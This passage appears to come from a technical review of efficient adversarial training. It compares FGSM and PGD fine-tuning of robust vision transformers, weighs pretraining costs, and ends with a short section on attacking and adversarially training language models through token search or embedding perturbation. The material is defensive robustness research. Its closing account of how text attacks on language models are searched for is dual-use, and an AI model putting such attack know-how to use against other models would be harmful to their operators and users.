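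Their model can classify ImageNet images by matching them with class descriptions. Its accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier model, an ordinary CLIP made robust by brief fine-tuning on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 74.8% and 74.9%. The new model was larger and trained on different data, so not all of the 17.5-point gain is due to training adversarially from the start.

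### Fine-tuning a robust network with FGSM

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, tested whether FGSM is good enough for fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing network on a new task. They took two transformers already adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, a Swin-B and a ViT-B/16, and fine-tuned both on five smaller datasets with either seven-step PGD or plain FGSM. Most runs lasted 20 or 40 epochs.

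FGSM fine-tuning didn't collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Compared with PGD fine-tuning, it lowered the Swin-B's accuracy under ten-step PGD by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, averaged over the five datasets, and raised clean accuracy by 0.35 and 1.21 points. FGSM took about a quarter of the time, as expected from two gradient passes per batch instead of eight.

The Swin-B's average loss of robustness at 8/255 was largest on CIFAR-10. The table lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy under ten-step PGD.

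| Parameters trained | PGD fine-tuning | Minutes | FGSM fine-tuning | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.51% / 60.08% | 828 | 92.38% / 57.60% | 235 |
| Small added layers | 92.07% / 58.88% | 813 | 94.03% / 56.21% | 202 |
| Bias terms | 89.96% / 52.71% | 794 | 91.84% / 52.29% | 203 |
| Final layer only | 85.51% / 35.19% | 733 | 87.31% / 32.46% | 142 |

Training fewer parameters saves little time with PGD because the attack takes most of the computation. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) updates only about 5% of a network's parameters, chosen by the size of their gradients under attack. This reduces memory use but not the number of operations, since the method still computes the full gradient.

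Training fewer parameters makes FGSM more stable. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, full fine-tuning began to collapse at a perturbation size of 12/255, while training only the final layer remained stable at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that this restriction keeps the network's features from changing enough to reach the degenerate solution. Adding GradAlign at 8/255 took 51% more time and left average robust accuracy unchanged at 53.68%.

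The cause of the stability is less certain. When Zhao and Bagchi trained a network from scratch with FGSM on Caltech256 at 8/255, it lost nearly all its robustness, but that network was a ResNet-50, not a transformer, so both the architecture and the starting point had changed. Their main results use each run's best robust accuracy on the test images, which makes late declines less visible. They ran AutoAttack on two of the five datasets, using 1,000 images from each. FGSM was behind by only 0.1 to 0.5 points on average, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its results there.

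If a project has the compute for some multi-step training, that training seems to work best at the end. On a dataset of dog breeds at 8/255, Zhao and Bagchi trained the final layer first and then the whole network. Using FGSM in the first stage and PGD in the second gave 37.35% robust accuracy, the reverse order gave 35.47% in the same training time, and FGSM in both stages gave 35.34%. These differences are small, but they agree with the larger ImageNet experiments, where extra attack steps helped only in the final stage.

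### The cost of the starting point

Fine-tuning appears to save much less computation when the pretraining is counted too. Zhao and Bagchi used published weights from a toolkit called ARES 2.0. Wang and colleagues list a robust Swin-B, probably the same network, that processed 384 million training images with a three-step attack. At four passes per image, its training took about 1.5 billion passes. FGSM fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 takes 2 million passes (20 epochs of 50,000 images at two passes each), and PGD fine-tuning takes 8 million.

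Pretraining therefore takes about 770 times as many passes as FGSM fine-tuning. At the speeds Zhao and Bagchi measured, it would take roughly four months on one of their A100 GPUs. If the network serves only one task, switching the fine-tuning from PGD to FGSM would save about 0.4% of the total. The saving is a larger share if hundreds of projects share the pretrained network, or if its weights are already public.

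Fine-tuning a large pretrained network can take longer than training a small one from scratch. Zhao and Bagchi enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels to suit the pretrained network, which made every pass slower. Fine-tuning all the parameters with FGSM took 235 minutes, while LIET took 43 minutes to train a ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was similar, at 57.60% and 56.69% respectively, but the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy was nearly 12 points higher. The hardware and image sizes differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

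Suitable weights may also be hard to find. *EasyRobust* (2025) notes a shortage of pretrained robust models for ImageNet. Ordinary pretrained networks are easier to get, but they can't always replace robust ones. *Double Visual Defense* tried adversarial training on a model that answers questions about images. Training failed completely when the model's image network was an ordinary CLIP, but worked with the paper's robust version of CLIP.

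A short phase of ordinary training before adversarial training can still help a classifier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ignition Phase* that it lowered training costs by 8% to 25%, with similar or better robustness.

### Language models

The question-answering model in *Double Visual Defense* uses a language model to produce its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attack changes the image's pixels to make the next token wrong, and the model is trained to produce the correct token anyway. Pixels can change by small amounts, so PGD works as it does for a classifier.

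Text is harder to attack in this way because there is no small step from one token to another. Searching for harmful combinations of tokens takes many trials, and adversarial training would have to repeat the search as the weights change. It takes less compute to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. Gradient steps can change these numbers directly, so a few passes replace the search, much as FGSM replaced L-BFGS for images. But a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real token, so a model that resists these changes may still be vulnerable to harmful text and has to be tested on it separately.
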